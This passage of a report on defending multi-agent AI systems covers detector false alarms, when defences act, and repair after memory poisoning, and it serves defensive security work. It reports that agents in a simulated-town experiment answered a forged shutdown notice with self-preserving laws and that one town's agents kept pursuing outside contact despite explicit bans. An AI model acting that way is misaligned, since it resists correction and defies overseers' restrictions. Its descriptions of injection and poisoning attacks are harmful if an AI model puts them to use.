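| 0.13% (needed for one task in twenty) | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2.3% (Paul and Nandy's message classifier) | 61% | 0.9 |
| 3% (illustration) | 70% | 1.2 |
| 5% (AcMAS, with rounds) | 87% | 2.0 |
| 23% (G-Safeguard in the AcMAS tests) | over 99.9% | 9.2 |

These rates come from different tests, and the classifier checked messages rather than agents, so the rates can't be used to rank the detectors. The table does show why a rate that looks small in a paper may be too high for a group that works for several rounds.

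Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The supplier team's dispatcher writes about recipients and attachments every week, so a detector that flags these messages in round 1 will probably flag them in round 5. If each agent is either flagged in all five rounds or in none, only 22% of harmless tasks have a false alarm at the 3% rate, but each of those tasks has at least five (own arithmetic). The average is still 1.2 false alarms per task.

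### Why most alarms would be false

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 90% of attacked tasks. The table shows how many flagged tasks were really under attack (own arithmetic).

| Tasks under attack | If 70% of harmless tasks have a false alarm | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.3% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.13% | 8% |

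In the last row, a company that runs 1,000 tasks would investigate about 700 harmless ones to find a single attack. At two minutes each, this would take about 23 hours, and staff would probably stop reading the alarms long before they finished.

Experiments avoid this problem because attackers are common in them. SAIGuard's main tests put three attackers in each group of eight. If a detector caught 90% of attackers there and wrongly flagged 3% of honest agents, about 95% of the agents it flagged would be attackers (own arithmetic). With the same error rates, almost all alarms in the 1,000 tasks above would be false. An F1 score from a test like this therefore can't predict how useful the alarms will be in practice.

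### What the response does to honest agents

The damage from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A warning takes up someone's attention. If the system blocks a message and has the sender rewrite it, the false alarm adds one model call. For a task with 40 agent responses and an average of 1.2 false alarms, that adds only about 3% to the calls.

Removing an agent by mistake is far more disruptive. At a 3% error rate, the supplier team's reader has a 14% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in five rounds (own arithmetic). If each flag meant permanent removal, about one weekly report in seven could lose its source of supplier data. Wrongly flagging a hub does even more damage. In BlindGuard's star network, a wrong flag on the central agent ended all communication.

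AcMAS has a gentler response, because it barely corrects an agent just above the threshold, so a borderline false alarm should change little.

The company could also wait for two flags in a row before removing an agent. If the detector's errors were independent, the share of harmless tasks that lose an agent would fall from 70% to about 3% (own arithmetic). However, waiting gives a real attacker another round, and it helps much less if the detector keeps making the same mistake about the dispatcher.

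Structural rules also block harmless work. In Shavit's test with GPT-4o, a fixed list of tools flagged 16.2% of harmless tasks, and in the tests by Hagag and colleagues, a mesh completed fewer harmless browser tasks than a star. But a rule's mistakes are easier to correct than a detector's, which may have no simple cause, because a rule blocks the same action every time. Once the company learns that the dispatcher can't write to a new supplier, it can add that supplier's address.

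### Acting before the harm

Yang and colleagues point out that a defence meant to prevent harm must act before the harm becomes irreversible. The supplier team's email illustrates what this requires.

| Defence | When it acts | Where the planted request may be by then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-address list | When the dispatcher tries to send the email | In every agent and in the archive |
| Check before delivery | Before the archivist receives the reader's summary | Only in the reader |
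| Check after a round | When the agents have finished their work for that round | Anywhere, including outside the company |

The address list takes effect very late, but still before the folder leaves. The check before delivery can also protect the archive, but it delays every message. If a check takes 100 milliseconds and 30 messages must pass one after another, it adds three seconds to the task (own example). A check after the round can run in the background without slowing the agents, but any agents it flags will have kept working until then.

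Shahriar and colleagues found that most defences intervene before the model runs and only a minority monitor what happens afterwards. Early checks suit irreversible harms, but they are based on less observed behaviour.

A company could reduce this conflict by checking most strictly where the harm would be permanent. If the team sends one email per task, a single check on the email tool with a 3% error rate interrupts 3% of harmless tasks instead of 70%. But the check would need information about where the request came from, because by then the request looks like an ordinary task from a colleague.

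The company can reverse some actions by deleting a false note, restoring an old version of a file, or canceling a permission. It can replace a leaked password, but it can't undo what an attacker did with the old one. It also can't make the contracts confidential again once an outsider has read them.

Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six test agents email accounts, persistent file storage and unrestricted command-line access, then let 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks. The researchers recorded ten security vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. The agents ran scripts and sent emails, and shutting down an agent afterwards would not have recalled its emails.

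### Sixteen days in simulated towns

Harm can also begin after an attack seems to be over. The agent mentioned at the start, which revisited a stored address after about 46 hours, was part of Emergence World 2, an experiment that the New York start-up Emergence AI began on 29 June 2026. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), all the towns started with the same ten agent profiles, buildings and more than 120 tools, and differed only in their language models.

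Inc. Russia lists a mixed town and seven that each used a single model: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.7 Max, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Mistral Medium 3.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The Grok town ended on its fourth day, when all ten agents ran out of the energy they needed to keep operating. The description of 80 agents over 16 days is therefore slightly inaccurate. Among press accounts, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) gives seven towns, perhaps leaving out the mixed one, while *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) gives eight.

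The first attack came in three waves between days 4 and 7, in messages that contained or linked to malicious instructions. Agents in all seven towns still running recognised the danger, but some saved the content in long-term memory as useful technical information, so the link could resurface after the attack ended.

One late attempt in an experiment with more than 850,000 model calls can't show how common such delays are. Techno-Science also notes that the researchers built the environment to expose weaknesses. The researchers suggest longer security tests and a clearer separation between agents' memories and their tools.

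The second attack shows why correcting a false statement may not be enough. On day 10, the agents received a forged notice that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI, including their town. The Gemini agents passed a "legacy preservation" act 78 minutes later. Over the next five days, they approved several more constitutional changes, including one that abolished the central bank. Agents in the DeepSeek town checked the story and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating.

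To repair the town, someone would have had to find every decision that relied on the notice and decide which ones still made sense without it, because deleting the notice would not have restored the bank.

New instructions may not remove an old plan either. In the Claude town, the agents decided to contact people outside the simulation. Inc. Russia reports that this shared goal persisted through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the agents' standing instructions. Nobody had injected the goal, but a company trying to stop an injected plan could face the same difficulty.

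### What remains after the source is gone

Experiments on single agents suggest that getting an instruction into an agent's memory is easier than getting the agent to act on it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes *GhostWriter*, an attack that arrives by email or calendar invitation. The researchers tested it in 16 scenarios on several models and memory designs, without an active defence. On average, the agents stored the malicious content in 98% of cases and acted on it in 60% of the cases where they retrieved it. A security test that checked only for immediate harm could therefore have passed an agent whose memory was already contaminated.

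The task that triggers the harm may look innocent. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) built 200 simulated workspaces in which the attacker's goal appeared only in the agent's memory file, so screening the user's request and the task's own files would not find it. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) points to saved preferences and knowledge bases as other places where an instruction can remain between sessions.

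After an attack on a group of agents, a clean-up team may have hundreds of places to search. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied attacks that spread through shared files. Its largest simulations had 30 agents, about 190 tasks and three poisoned files at the start. In each of 12 runs, the agents wrote 441 to 658 files, and 77 to 148 writer–reader pairs formed as agents read each other's work. Runs ended after 51 to 55 time steps, when the attack had infected every agent or could reach no more. The researchers ran each combination of model and simulation only once and treat the results as descriptive.

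For the supplier team, deleting the poisoned PDF leaves several possible traces:

| What may remain | What the company would need to do |
|---|---|
| The request in the archive and in agents' own memories | Find and remove every copy, including reworded ones |
| Files based on the request | Restore or rewrite them |
| Permissions that agents passed on | Cancel them and replace any shared passwords |
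| Helper agents that inherited the request | Stop them, then restart them with clean memories |

The company should first stop the affected agents from writing or creating other agents, then clean the shared records, and restart the agents last. If it cleans the archive while the writer still has the request in its working context, the writer may file the request again.

### Tracing and reversing the damage

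Restoring the whole archive from a backup is the simplest repair. Suppose the archivist files 40 notes a day and the company discovers the attack after two days. Restoring the copy from before the attack removes the planted request and all 80 notes written since, even if only four were contaminated (own example). It also doesn't change the agents' private memories, so any contamination there remains.

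To remove only the four bad notes, the company needs a record of which item came from which. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced AScope, which builds such a record from two sets of logs. One contains the agents' messages and tool calls, and the other the operating system's record of programs, files and network connections. AScope joins events that depend on one another into paths, so an operator could follow a request from an email through several agents to a changed file.

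AScope scores each path by adding up the risk of its events,

score = γ^(tₘ − t₁) · w₁ + … + γ^(tₘ − tₘ) · wₘ,

where w₁ to wₘ are the events' risk scores, t₁ to tₘ are their times, and γ is at most 1. Events involving sensitive data or untrusted destinations have higher risk scores. A language model then reviews the highest-scoring paths for leaks, unauthorised control and actions that don't fit the user's request.

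If γ is below 1, older events count for less, which could make delayed attacks harder to detect. With γ = 0.9 per hour, an event from 46 hours ago keeps less than 1% of its weight (own example). Setting γ to 1 would keep its full weight but also let old, harmless events build up in the score.

In tests on ten multi-agent scenarios that its researchers built, AScope reached an F1 score of 85.3% for individual items, such as an agent or a file, and 66.7% for complete attack paths. A partial path may be enough to raise an alarm, but it is less useful for repair, because one missed contaminated note could restart the problem. If a tracer had an independent 85% chance of finding each note, it would find all of them 52% of the time if there were four and 20% of the time if there were ten (own arithmetic).

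AScope outputs a verdict and a short explanation, so someone still has to reverse the damage. PropGuard automates more of the repair by correcting the source and having the affected agents redo their later work. In the tests described earlier, this protected groups better than cutting links. Those tests cover one task at a time, so they don't show whether a leftover copy would cause problems days later.

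Redoing work also takes time. If seven agents each make one call per round, and the company finds after round 4 that an error entered in round 2, repeating rounds 2 to 4 takes 21 calls. A good record of dependencies would reduce that number by showing which agents never used the contaminated material. Repeating the rounds can't recall an email sent in round 3. If the alarm was false, the company pays for the repeated calls but keeps every agent.
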